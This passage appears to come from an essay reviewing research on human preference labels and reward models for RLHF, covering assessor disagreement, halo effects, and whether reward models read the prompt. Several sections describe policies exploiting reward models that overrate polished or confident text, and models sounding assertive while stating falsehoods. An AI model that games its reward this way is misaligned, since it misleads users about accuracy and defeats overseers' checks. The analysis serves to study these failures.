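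| TREC-4, all three assessors together | 0.30 | |
| TREC-6, official and Waterloo assessors | 0.33 | |
| Voorhees's study in Parry and colleagues' comparison, collection not named | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Deep Learning 2019, original and new annotators | 0.15 | 0.897 |

The second row comes from *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data. The secondary assessors reread 91% of the documents that the topic authors accepted but only 14% of those they rejected. The original overlaps were too high because the secondary assessors never saw many documents that they alone would have accepted. The figures of 0.36 and 0.890 probably refer to TREC-6, so they don't correct the TREC-4 result. The comparison lists topics with titles, descriptions and narratives, and TREC-4 topics had only descriptions. However, 0.36 doesn't quite match the 0.33 that others report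 for TREC-6.

Parry and colleagues also estimated how well a person would do as a search system by treating the new annotators' grades as a ranking and scoring it against the official judgments. Their measure, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant passages in the first ten results, with more for better grades and higher positions, and divides the total by the highest achievable. The annotators' averaged grades scored 0.81, give or take 0.05, and the best current systems in the study score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would match the original assessors' reading of the queries better than other competent people do, which is not obviously an improvement.

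Some systems ranked lower under the new judgments. One that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly, while RankZephyr, an open model trained to imitate rankings by larger language models, often rose. The researchers suspect that years of development against the same official judgments have overfitted some systems to one set of opinions, but they attribute the GPT-4o system's fall mostly to its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the passages. Overfitting could plausibly explain some of the changes, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

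### What a narrative can settle

After grading, each annotator wrote down the narrative they had in mind. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one had imagined the sibling of a person with cerebral palsy who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every result, having imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the connection between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, and agreement on the query was barely better than chance.

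Agreement was almost as low for the query "is cdg airport in main paris", although both annotators wanted a distance or travel time from the airport to the city. They differed on what else deserved partial credit. One accepted passages about the cost of the journey, while the other required at least the airport's location relative to Paris.

The team then assigned set narratives for three queries, on which agreement had been low, middling and high. For each query, half the annotators used one narrative and half used another. Agreement was still much lower on the first query than on the second, and in several cases annotators with different narratives agreed well. Parry and colleagues conclude that the biggest source of disagreement is ambiguity in the query's wording, regardless of the narrative.

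They also say that fixing a narrative reduces ambiguity, but the improvements they report are differences between queries. Measuring the benefit of a narrative would require comparing agreement on the same query with and without one, and three queries would be too few anyway. Earlier evidence is also mixed. The 2012 reanalysis cites a study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors, and another in which most of the errors that participants appealed were plain failures to follow the guidelines. Participants appealed only judgments they considered clearly wrong, so the second study is weak evidence about ordinary disagreements. Developers could rule out some misreadings by writing narratives for prompts, but should expect disagreement to remain.

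### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

As in search evaluation, annotators' disagreements matter little for reward models when they are random, because random errors mostly average out over many examples. Suppose search system A is better than system B by 0.05 points on every topic, and an assessor's personal reading shifts the gap at random on each topic, with a standard deviation of 0.15. On a single topic, B would score higher 37% of the time. Over 50 topics, the standard deviation of the average shift falls to 0.15/√50, or about 0.02, and B would score higher less than 1% of the time.

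Now suppose that B tends to find well-written pages, and every assessor scores it 0.06 points too high on every topic. The average gap becomes −0.01. B then comes out ahead 68% of the time over 50 topics, and almost always over 5,000. Adding topics averages out the assessors' random errors but not the error they share, so a larger test is more likely to wrongly put B ahead.

A high tau would not reveal the problem, because three assessors who all favor good writing would produce rankings that all put B first. Voorhees measured whether different assessors' judgments would favor the same systems, and the Waterloo experiment extended this to people with a different background. Neither experiment could detect a preference that all its participants shared.

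The same arithmetic applies to preference labels for the clumsy message to the landlord and the polished letter. If annotators understand the task but 30% carelessly pick the letter, the Bradley-Terry model scores the message higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a shared liking for polish instead leads 60% to pick the letter, the model scores the letter higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. More labels would make either estimate more precise, but they wouldn't change which response scores higher.

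RLHF uses reward scores to train a policy, whereas a search test ends with a ranking. The policy that maximises the InstructGPT objective multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model writes the message and the letter equally often and β is 0.02, a reward lead of 0.41 gives the letter odds of more than 600 million to one. The policy would write the polished letter essentially every time, although 40% of the annotators preferred the message.

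With the careless annotators, the same formula makes the policy write the right message almost every time, even though 30% of the labels were wrong. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and the odds depend on the scale of the scores. But in both cases optimization turns a modest majority into a near certainty, so the kind of error that produced the majority matters a great deal.

The policy also has more freedom than a search system, which can only choose among documents that other people have written. If a reward model has learned to score polished responses higher on many kinds of request, the policy can add polish to everything it writes. The problem is milder for the search systems that developers tuned for years against the 2019 judgments, because those systems could be fitted to a fixed set of opinions but couldn't rewrite the passages to suit the assessor.

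Independent errors can also cause problems in RLHF, because they average out only where the reward model has many labels for similar responses. Where it has few, it may learn from one annotator's mistake, and a policy that tries many responses can find one that the model overrates. Some shared errors are harmless. Annotators who are generous to every response, for instance, leave the gap between two scores unchanged. The dangerous errors are those that consistently favour one kind of response over another.

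### What preference annotators disagree about

Until recently, nobody could study disagreement in the main public preference datasets, because each comparison had only one label, either from a single annotator or merged from several. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the ratings.

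The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. To check the scheme, three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they agreed moderately well.

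| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
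| Errors | Mistakes, inventions and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have more than one cause of disagreement, so the columns add up to more than 100% and the rows within a class can't be added to get its total. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why it has many more disputes about refusals.

About a fifth of the disagreements at first appear to concern what the user asked for, and at least two-fifths appear to concern style. One underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduces itself as a server in ordinary prose, while the other displays a database prompt and waits for a command. Annotators who disagree about these responses may still agree on the quality of the writing. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) likewise names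 prompts that allow several answers as one of two sources of subjectivity in preferences.

Much of the class labelled style, however, depends on the request. In one verbosity case, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while another has 53. Whether 356 words is too many depends on how much help the user wanted, so verbosity here resembles scope, one of Xu and Chen's five qualities. In a complexity case, the user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and isn't sure what it means. A well-written technical explanation could still fail to help that person. Even aesthetic taste can be part of the task, as when a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

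A fifth is therefore better read as the minimum share of disagreements that were about the request. The true share could be much higher, depending on how many disputes about length and complexity were really about what the person needed. The categories don't show how many were, because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses. To find out, a developer would have to ask annotators what they thought the user wanted.

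The figures also cover only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. If all four annotators had picked the polished letter to the landlord, the pair would count as high agreement and wouldn't appear in the table. A shared preference for polish could therefore be common in these datasets without raising the rate of disagreement, and a strong enough preference would lower it.

### How reward models treat divided opinions

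The Bradley-Terry model can represent divided opinion among annotators as a small reward gap, or as no gap if they split evenly. But a developer who trains on the majority choice loses the record of how divided they were, because a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and measured how strongly the models favoured one response in new pairs. On MultiPref, the model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning for pairs where nobody opposed the majority, 80% for diverging pairs, and 82% for pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The corresponding figures on HelpSteer2 were 75%, 72% and 73%.

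Training on every individual label made the models less confident overall but hardly better at recognising the pairs that divided annotators. The MultiPref figures fell to 67% for pairs annotators agreed on and 66% for pairs they disagreed on. A reward model has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it, and keeping the dissenting labels was not enough to achieve this.

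As a remedy, the researchers built a reward model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. A large spread means people's opinions of the response differ widely. The researchers then tested how well various models could tell diverging pairs from agreed ones. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models, judged by the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards, scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models.

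So a second output can capture information that a single score loses, without reducing accuracy, although the improvement is modest. But it doesn't separate responsiveness from quality. A developer who saw a wide spread for the imitation database server would know that people disagree about it, but not whether they read the request differently or just dislike the performance.

Language models acting as judges were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, they picked a winner for 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. For ambiguous requests, they gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify. Either approach can be sensible, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to ask less often, regardless of what its users preferred.

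### Annotators who are consistent about the wrong thing

Removing annotators who contradict themselves from preference data can shift the results in a particular direction, as well as reduce noise, if their errors aren't random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that the inconsistency was systematic in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

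The ratings most affected here concern harm, on which people may not have formed an opinion before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgments to be more stable when one response is clearly better than the other, as would be true in many comparisons of responses to ordinary requests. Their figures therefore don't estimate how much a liking for polish distorts preference labels, but they give a reason to doubt that errors in those labels are independent, which averaging relies on.

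The same researchers point out that consistency checks miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give identical answers a month later and pass every reliability test while measuring something different from the others. An annotator who takes "better" to mean "better written" would also pass, and would choose the polished letter to the landlord every time.

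## An experiment with one overall score and ten separate error labels

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of people score responses as a whole and another group mark specific errors in the same responses, then checked which errors lowered the scores. Responses that didn't do what was asked got much lower overall scores, which favours keeping a single score. But factual errors had only a weak effect on the scores, and asking about each error separately didn't fully solve that problem, because annotators' answers to one question affected their answers to others.

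### Two groups judging the same responses

The prompts covered three tasks: summarising a news article, writing a product description from a specification and answering a how-to question. The 900 responses came from four language models and human writers. Crowdworkers contributed 4,440 annotations, including quality checks. They saw two responses to a prompt at a time but rated each one individually.

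The first group scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the prompt themselves. The second group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors in each response. Nobody could join both groups. The second group earned 60 pence per pair of responses, twice as much as the first, which gives a rough idea of what the extra questions cost.

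The researchers measured annotators' agreement on each error with a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Refusals are easy to recognize, whereas checking facts takes work. The researchers told annotators to use Wikipedia or Google, but some probably didn't.

### Which errors lowered the overall score

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts a response's overall score from its errors:

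predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the score of a response with no errors, each e is 1 if annotators marked that error and 0 otherwise, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. Hosking and colleagues fitted the weights with Lasso regression, which penalizes large weights, so weak predictors get a weight of exactly zero. The table gives the weights, along with how often annotators marked each error, averaged over the four models and the human writers.

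| Error | What annotators looked for | Points lost | Outputs marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines a reasonable request | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Formatting | Breaks a format or length requirement in the prompt | 0.76 | 2.6% |
| Relevance | Goes off topic or adds irrelevant information | 0.60 | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeats itself | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| Factuality | States something false, whatever the prompt said | 0.35 | 6.0% |
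| Inconsistency | Misrepresents or changes information from the prompt | 0.21 | 5.7% |
| Contradiction | Contradicts itself | 0 | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Has grammar or spelling mistakes | 0 | 1.1% |
| Scope | Acts like a person or offers things a chatbot can't do | 0 | 0.7% |
| Harm | Is unsafe or offensive | 0 | 0.3% |

The three errors that lower the score most are all failures of responsiveness. Formatting errors count as such because the question was about requirements in the prompt. The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later preference dataset, likewise count a missing table as a failure to follow instructions if the user asked for one. The polished letter to the landlord breaks the two-sentence limit and raises matters the tenant never mentioned, so it would lose 1.36 points by these weights.

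Inconsistency is also partly a failure of responsiveness, but it lowered the overall score the least of the six errors with any weight. The message that gives the landlord the wrong number of days would lose only 0.21 points. Overall scores therefore seem to drop much more for an obvious failure to do the task than for a wrong detail in a response that otherwise does it.

The weights don't show how annotators would weigh writing quality against responsiveness. Bad grammar was so rare that the regression could hardly estimate its effect on the overall score, and the Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most. The clumsy message to the landlord might have lost many points or none. The refusal weight is based on only about 17 responses, although the ranking of the errors changed little when the researchers left out one error type at a time. None of the ten questions covers whether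 the response omitted something the user wanted, which is the letter's worst fault.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that people don't mind them much or that they don't notice them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because it uses only the errors that the second group noticed, and the first group may have missed many of the same ones. Noisy labels also tend to lower a regression weight, and the factuality labels were the noisiest. Whether people don't mind factual errors or don't notice them, the overall score will give a reward model little information about whether a response is true.

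Annotators in the second group also gave each response an overall score after checking it for errors, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the first group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed annotators to care about the errors it listed. That is plausible, but some of the increase may simply be because the same person supplied both the error labels and the score, so disliking a response could have affected both.

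### Responses shown with the wrong prompt

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a response to the prompt shown with a mismatched one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the mismatched response lower over 97% of the time. An overall score therefore reflects a complete failure to address the request, at least when the annotator can compare the response with one that does address it. Researchers have also tested reward models with mismatched responses.

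The swap also tests whether people judge other qualities separately. The mismatched responses came from the same models as the rest, so they should have contained about as many false statements and contradictions. Annotators correctly marked them as less relevant and less consistent with the prompt, and didn't mark them as more repetitive or more likely to be refusals. But they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although pairing a response with the wrong prompt can't make it contradict itself.

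The instructions had warned against this mistake by telling annotators to judge each error separately where possible. In their example, a response that is correct but irrelevant should fail on relevance and pass on factuality and contradiction.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators' first impressions produced a halo effect, an idea that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Thorndike's 1920 work. In ordinary ratings, a halo is hard to tell apart from real quality, since a careful writer may produce text that is both relevant and accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, therefore counts as halo only the correlation between a rater's marks that true ability doesn't explain. The swap nearly meets this standard because it changes the responses' relevance but not their quality in other respects.

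The evidence on factuality is weaker than the evidence on contradiction. If someone asks for a description of one kettle and gets a description of another, the stated capacity may be right for the second kettle and wrong for the first. An annotator could call that a factual error without being swayed by a general impression of the response. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) similarly describes a difficulty in separating factuality from the input. This explanation doesn't apply to self-contradiction, though some annotators may have misread the question and marked responses that contradicted the prompt.

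The halo effect didn't influence every error label. Annotators judged repetition and refusal, which are easy to see in the text, about the same in both settings. Their overall impression seems to matter more when an error is hard to identify. If so, a developer can reduce the halo effect by asking questions that annotators can answer quickly from the text, but not simply by asking more questions.

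The concern with the polished letter is the opposite effect, that good writing makes a response seem to do what the user asked. The swap doesn't test for that. It also doesn't test near misses, because a response to an unrelated prompt is much easier to catch than a gracious letter about rent that never mentions the delay.

### Confident wording and missed errors

A second experiment did vary the style. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. Some responses had no style instruction. The models produced 1,500 responses in total. Separate groups gave overall scores, marked errors and rated how assertive and complex each response was.

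A change of tone might also change the number of real errors, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs and used their own labels as an estimate of the truth. The table shows the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers found each type of error.

| Error | Who checked | Cautious | No style instruction | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
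| Factuality | Crowdworkers | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| | Researchers | 12.5 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| Inconsistency | Crowdworkers | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| | Researchers | 14.6 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Relevance | Crowdworkers | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| | Researchers | 14.6 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Formatting | Crowdworkers | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| | Researchers | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As the tone became more confident, the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. In assertive responses, the crowdworkers' rate was less than a tenth of the researchers'. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers found, but they underestimated how repetitive both complex and assertive responses were.

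Cautious responses went off topic more often, and the crowdworkers marked these errors about as often as the researchers did. For example, when asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model instructed to be cautious said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The crowdworkers marked more formatting errors than the researchers did at every tone. Neither assertiveness nor complexity significantly affected how the crowdworkers judged relevance or formatting.

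This asymmetry is the experiment's best evidence for asking about responsiveness separately. If confident prose can hide a false statement but not a change of subject, then judgments of whether a response did the task should depend less on style than judgments of whether it is true. A reward model trained on judgments about the task would give a score that the policy couldn't easily raise with confident prose.

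The inconsistency results limit this argument. Annotators could have caught these errors by comparing the response with the prompt, without looking anything up, but confident wording still led them to miss many. Whether they catch an error seems to depend on how much effort the check takes. Seeing that a summary is about the right article takes a moment, but checking every figure in it against the article takes several minutes. Judgments of responsiveness may therefore be reliable only for broad features such as subject and format, and a message that gets the number of days wrong could still pass if it sounds confident.

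The sample is also small, with at most 60 responses behind each percentage. The 5.3% for relevance in assertive responses represents about three errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of tone on relevance judgments. The researchers also weren't neutral judges, as they acknowledge, because they were testing their own hypothesis.

Across all the responses, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Better responses may simply sound more confident, so these figures don't show that people reward confidence for its own sake. The average scores for each tone are a little more informative: 3.75 with no style instruction, 3.84 for assertive responses and 2.95 for cautious ones. Asking for assertiveness therefore barely raised scores, but asking for caution lowered them a lot. Some of that drop was probably deserved, since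 the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and produced answers like the one about ordinary gin.

Hosking and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether RLHF caused the difference.

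### Later evidence from newer models

All these responses came from 2023 models, which were much weaker than today's, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about annotators may remain valid for longer, but newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

Tone is still a poor guide to whether a model is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so readers who relied on hedges would have missed most errors. People do respond to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's wrong messages, and people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. When the system chose where to hedge, the differences were not significant.

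Better tools can help annotators check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that on comparisons with a fairly objective answer, people working without AI tools matched the original human labels 81% of the time, while people who guided language models equipped with tools and relevant examples matched them 93% of the time. The original labels may contain errors, but the gap suggests that some of the weakness on factuality comes from the effort that checking takes.

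Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, ran a similar regression on about 5,000 human choices between long answers to questions. They used automatic tools to score each answer on nine qualities. Coherence and completeness predicted the choices best, and factuality had a moderate influence, roughly in line with the earlier result. Relevance had a negative weight, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues. Jahan and colleagues suggest that both answers in a pair may have been about equally relevant, in which case relevance couldn't explain the choice. Completeness, which the earlier checklist didn't include, may also have captured much of what people mean by a responsive answer.

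Other studies suggest that responsiveness can be hard to judge. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of four chatbots often confused relevance with correctness, consistency and whether the answer had good sources. The study had only three evaluators, all from the research team, but they were academics with detailed instructions.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared researchers' ratings of 1,200 texts, on a scale from 0 to 2, with an AI judge's ratings. The judge and the researchers agreed less on instruction following than on fluency, mostly because the judge rated 176 texts as strongly connected to the instruction when the researchers rated the connection as weak. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) similarly found that AI judges' relevance ratings were close to people's on average but unreliable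 for individual responses.

The AI judges could be at fault in both cases, so these results don't show that people find responsiveness hard to judge. Both studies also used graded scales, whereas Hosking and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about specific failures. Annotators may find it easier to judge whether a message goes off topic than how fully it does what the tenant wanted.

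## Tests of whether reward models read the request

Hosking and colleagues found that people nearly always rate a response lower when it is shown with the wrong prompt. A reward model trained on people's choices may not learn to do the same, because its training error can fall even if it ignores the prompt.

Two studies tested whether reward models use the prompt. In one, a reward model lost little accuracy when researchers deleted 90% of the conversation that preceded the response. In the other, reward models almost always scored a response higher under its own prompt than under a different one. Both results can be true, because a reward model could score a response lower under the wrong prompt and still rank two responses to the same prompt badly.

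### Deleting the conversation

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They deleted more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still preferred the response annotators had chosen. Random guessing would match the annotators' choice 50% of the time.

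| Conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| First 50% | 71.9% |
| First 90% | 68.5% |
| First 97% | 61.8% |

The researchers conclude that the model relies mostly on the response. But they deleted text from the beginning, and the request usually comes at the end. When they had GPT-4o search long conversations for passages that mattered in judging the responses, it found them most often near the end. The last 10% of a 300-token conversation is 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough to hold "Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?", the request that ends one of their examples.

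The losses support this explanation. Deleting the first 90% of the conversation lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and deleting the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6, so the model was using its end. With only the last 3% left, the model still kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. Much of that advantage probably came from the responses themselves.

That isn't necessarily a fault, since some responses are worse under almost any request. People who saw only the last few words might also have predicted many of the labels. Without a human comparison, it is hard to know how much accuracy the model should have lost.

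### Attention scores and edited conversations

Dou and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that a language model gives to different parts of a text. The conversation received 5% to 22% of the attention, depending on the layer of the network, and they consider this too little. But the response received only 6% to 20%, and most of the attention went to markers that separate the parts of the text. One marker comes right after the conversation and can carry information from it, so the model may be using the conversation indirectly. The attention scores are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the request.

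The researchers then edited conversations so that the original response no longer fit. In one, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and the response suggests preparing meals in advance and trying new recipes. The reward model gave this response a score of 3.06. When they changed the conversation so that the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact, the same response still scored 2.91.

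In another conversation, a user who needs a laptop for work and browsing asks for laptops suited to office work, and the response lists gaming laptops. The reward model scored this response 1.52. When the researchers changed the last message to ask for "a few more laptops", the score rose to 2.36, although the user had said earlier what the laptop was for. The reward model evidently took the last message into account but gave too little weight to the earlier ones, which fits the deletion results.

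These examples are hand-picked, but the researchers also ran a larger test using data from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), in which each question comes with two scenarios that reverse which response is better. The reward model failed to change its preference in 81% of cases. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because recognising the topic of the question doesn't help to choose between the responses.

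However, the model had been trained only on HH-RLHF, not on scenarios of this kind. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* reports that a reward model fine-tuned on the scenario data did substantially better on new examples. Suitable training data can therefore correct at least part of the problem without a separate responsiveness score.

### Training the model to attend to the request

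Dou and colleagues' own remedy, AttnRM, changes the training loss. GPT-4o first marks which passages of a conversation matter for judging the responses. Training then minimises

Bradley-Terry loss − 0.5 × A + 0.2 × U

where A is the average attention to those passages and U measures how unevenly the attention is spread across them. The second term rewards attention to the relevant text, and the third discourages the model from meeting that goal by fixing on a few words.

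AttnRM lowered the score of the diet response from 2.89 to 1.57 after the edit. On four sets of comparisons unlike its training data, it averaged 60.7% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the standard model and about 60% for an existing method that combines several reward models. The improvement in accuracy was therefore small.

The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models to train policies. GPT-4o compared the resulting responses on 100 prompts for each task. The AttnRM policy beat the standard one 38% to 22% on helpfulness and 62% to 29% on summaries, and the rest were ties. The larger gain on summaries makes sense, because judging a summary properly requires the original text.

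More attention to the conversation wasn't always better. When the researchers quadrupled the weight on A, AttnRM's win rate, excluding ties, fell from 64% to 58% on familiar prompts. They think the model was neglecting response quality. All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter base model. The researchers report the scenario test only for the standard reward model, so it isn't clear whether AttnRM would change its preferences when it should.

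### Swapping the prompt

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, keeping each response fixed and changing the prompt. The table shows how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under every alternative, with the range across the six models.

| Alternative prompts | Own prompt scored highest | Guessing |
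|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 88–99% | 20% |
| Four prompts with similar words | 90–98% | 20% |
| Four prompts with similar meanings | 88–98% | 20% |
| Three related tasks, written by a language model | 94–97% | 25% |
| A broader question that includes the original | 90–95% | 50% |
| A narrower question within the original | 69–79% | 50% |

The last two guessing rates assume one alternative per response. Larger reward models (27 to 72 billion parameters) scored 97% to 99% against random prompts on the older HelpSteer dataset.

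Paraphrasing a prompt changed the score by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, while substituting a random prompt lowered it by 1.1 to 3.7. Unfamiliar wording alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

The narrower questions are the hardest alternatives and the closest to an ordinary failure of responsiveness. A response to a broad question may answer the narrower one but add material the user didn't request. Scoring such a response highly isn't always wrong, so 69% to 79% doesn't necessarily mean the models did badly. But they clearly do worse with some small changes to the request than with unrelated prompts.

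Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with a generic instruction, such as "Please respond." They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses rated by humans. For each prompt, they averaged each model's scores for the four responses, then correlated these averages with the average human ratings. The correlations were between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts but between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction, so without the real prompts, the models' scores barely reflected which prompts had received helpful responses.

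### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a reward model subtracts four points from any response that is off topic and otherwise scores only polish. It might score the tenant's clumsy message and the polished letter as follows:

| Prompt | Clumsy message | Polished letter |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the landlord that the rent will be late | 1 | 2 |
| Write a poem about a goldfish | −3 | −2 |

Both responses score four points higher under the rent prompt, so the model passes the swap test. But the letter scores one point higher than the other response under both prompts. Deleting the request wouldn't change that ranking, since the request shifts both scores equally.

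A model can also fail the swap test even though its ranking of the responses hasn't changed. Adding five points to every score under the goldfish prompt gives the message 2 and the letter 3. The letter still leads by one point, but the model fails because both responses now score higher under the wrong prompt.

In general, let c(x) be an amount added to every score under prompt x. It cancels between two responses to the same prompt, but not between two prompts for the same response:

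[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x′, y) + c(x′)] = r(x, y) − r(x′, y) + c(x) − c(x′)

The constants therefore don't affect Dou and colleagues' accuracy test, which compares responses to the same prompt, but they can change the results of a prompt swap.

Bradley-Terry training uses only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine any constant added to all of that prompt's rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that these constants don't affect the best policy under the RLHF objective either, because rewards affect that policy's odds between two responses only through their gap.

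This makes the diet example harder to interpret. The score could have dropped only slightly, from 3.06 to 2.91, because the model failed to detect the change of subject, or because it penalised the mismatch but generally gave higher scores under the new prompt. To find out, the researchers would also need to score a suitable response to the edited conversation. Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing reward gaps across prompts instead of single scores.

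Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked for a similar problem by replacing every response with the same generic reply. Two of the seven models tested still favoured the original prompt over the three related tasks 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so part of their preference for it did not depend on the response. The other five were at chance.

The training experiments also suggest that reward models can differ in how sensitive they are to the prompt yet be about equally good at picking the better response. Models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained either to predict ratings, which constrains the constants, or on Bradley-Terry comparisons, which don't. Replacing the prompt with a random one lowered scores by 2.75 standard deviations in the models trained on ratings and 2.00 in those trained on comparisons, but both groups picked the better of two responses about 75%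 of the time.

The constants do matter when a developer selects training data from many prompts at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, calculated on a separate set of responses. This didn't change the order of responses within each prompt, so pairwise accuracy stayed the same. But the new top 30% of responses across all prompts was less helpful than the old one, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the differences between prompts had contained useful information.

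### Ranking responses without the request

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried both deleting and swapping the prompt on reward models for mathematics. A small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. With one of the reward models, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four tests was:

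| What the reward model received | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8% |
| The real question and the solution | 35.2% |
| The solution only | 32.2% |
| A different question and the solution | 24.0% |

Deleting the question removed less than a third of the benefit of using reward models to choose solutions, while replacing it with a different question removed all of that benefit. Deletion probably did less damage because a solution usually restates the important numbers, so the reward model can check much of the working without the question. A different question supplies conflicting information. The differences were smaller when a stronger language model wrote the solutions, but deletion still did less damage than replacement when the reward models chose among eight or 16 solutions.

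These results resemble both earlier findings, but mathematics may be a special case. Nothing in the polished letter to the landlord shows that the tenant wanted to say the rent would be late, so a reward model without the request could check the letter's grammar but couldn't detect its most important omission.

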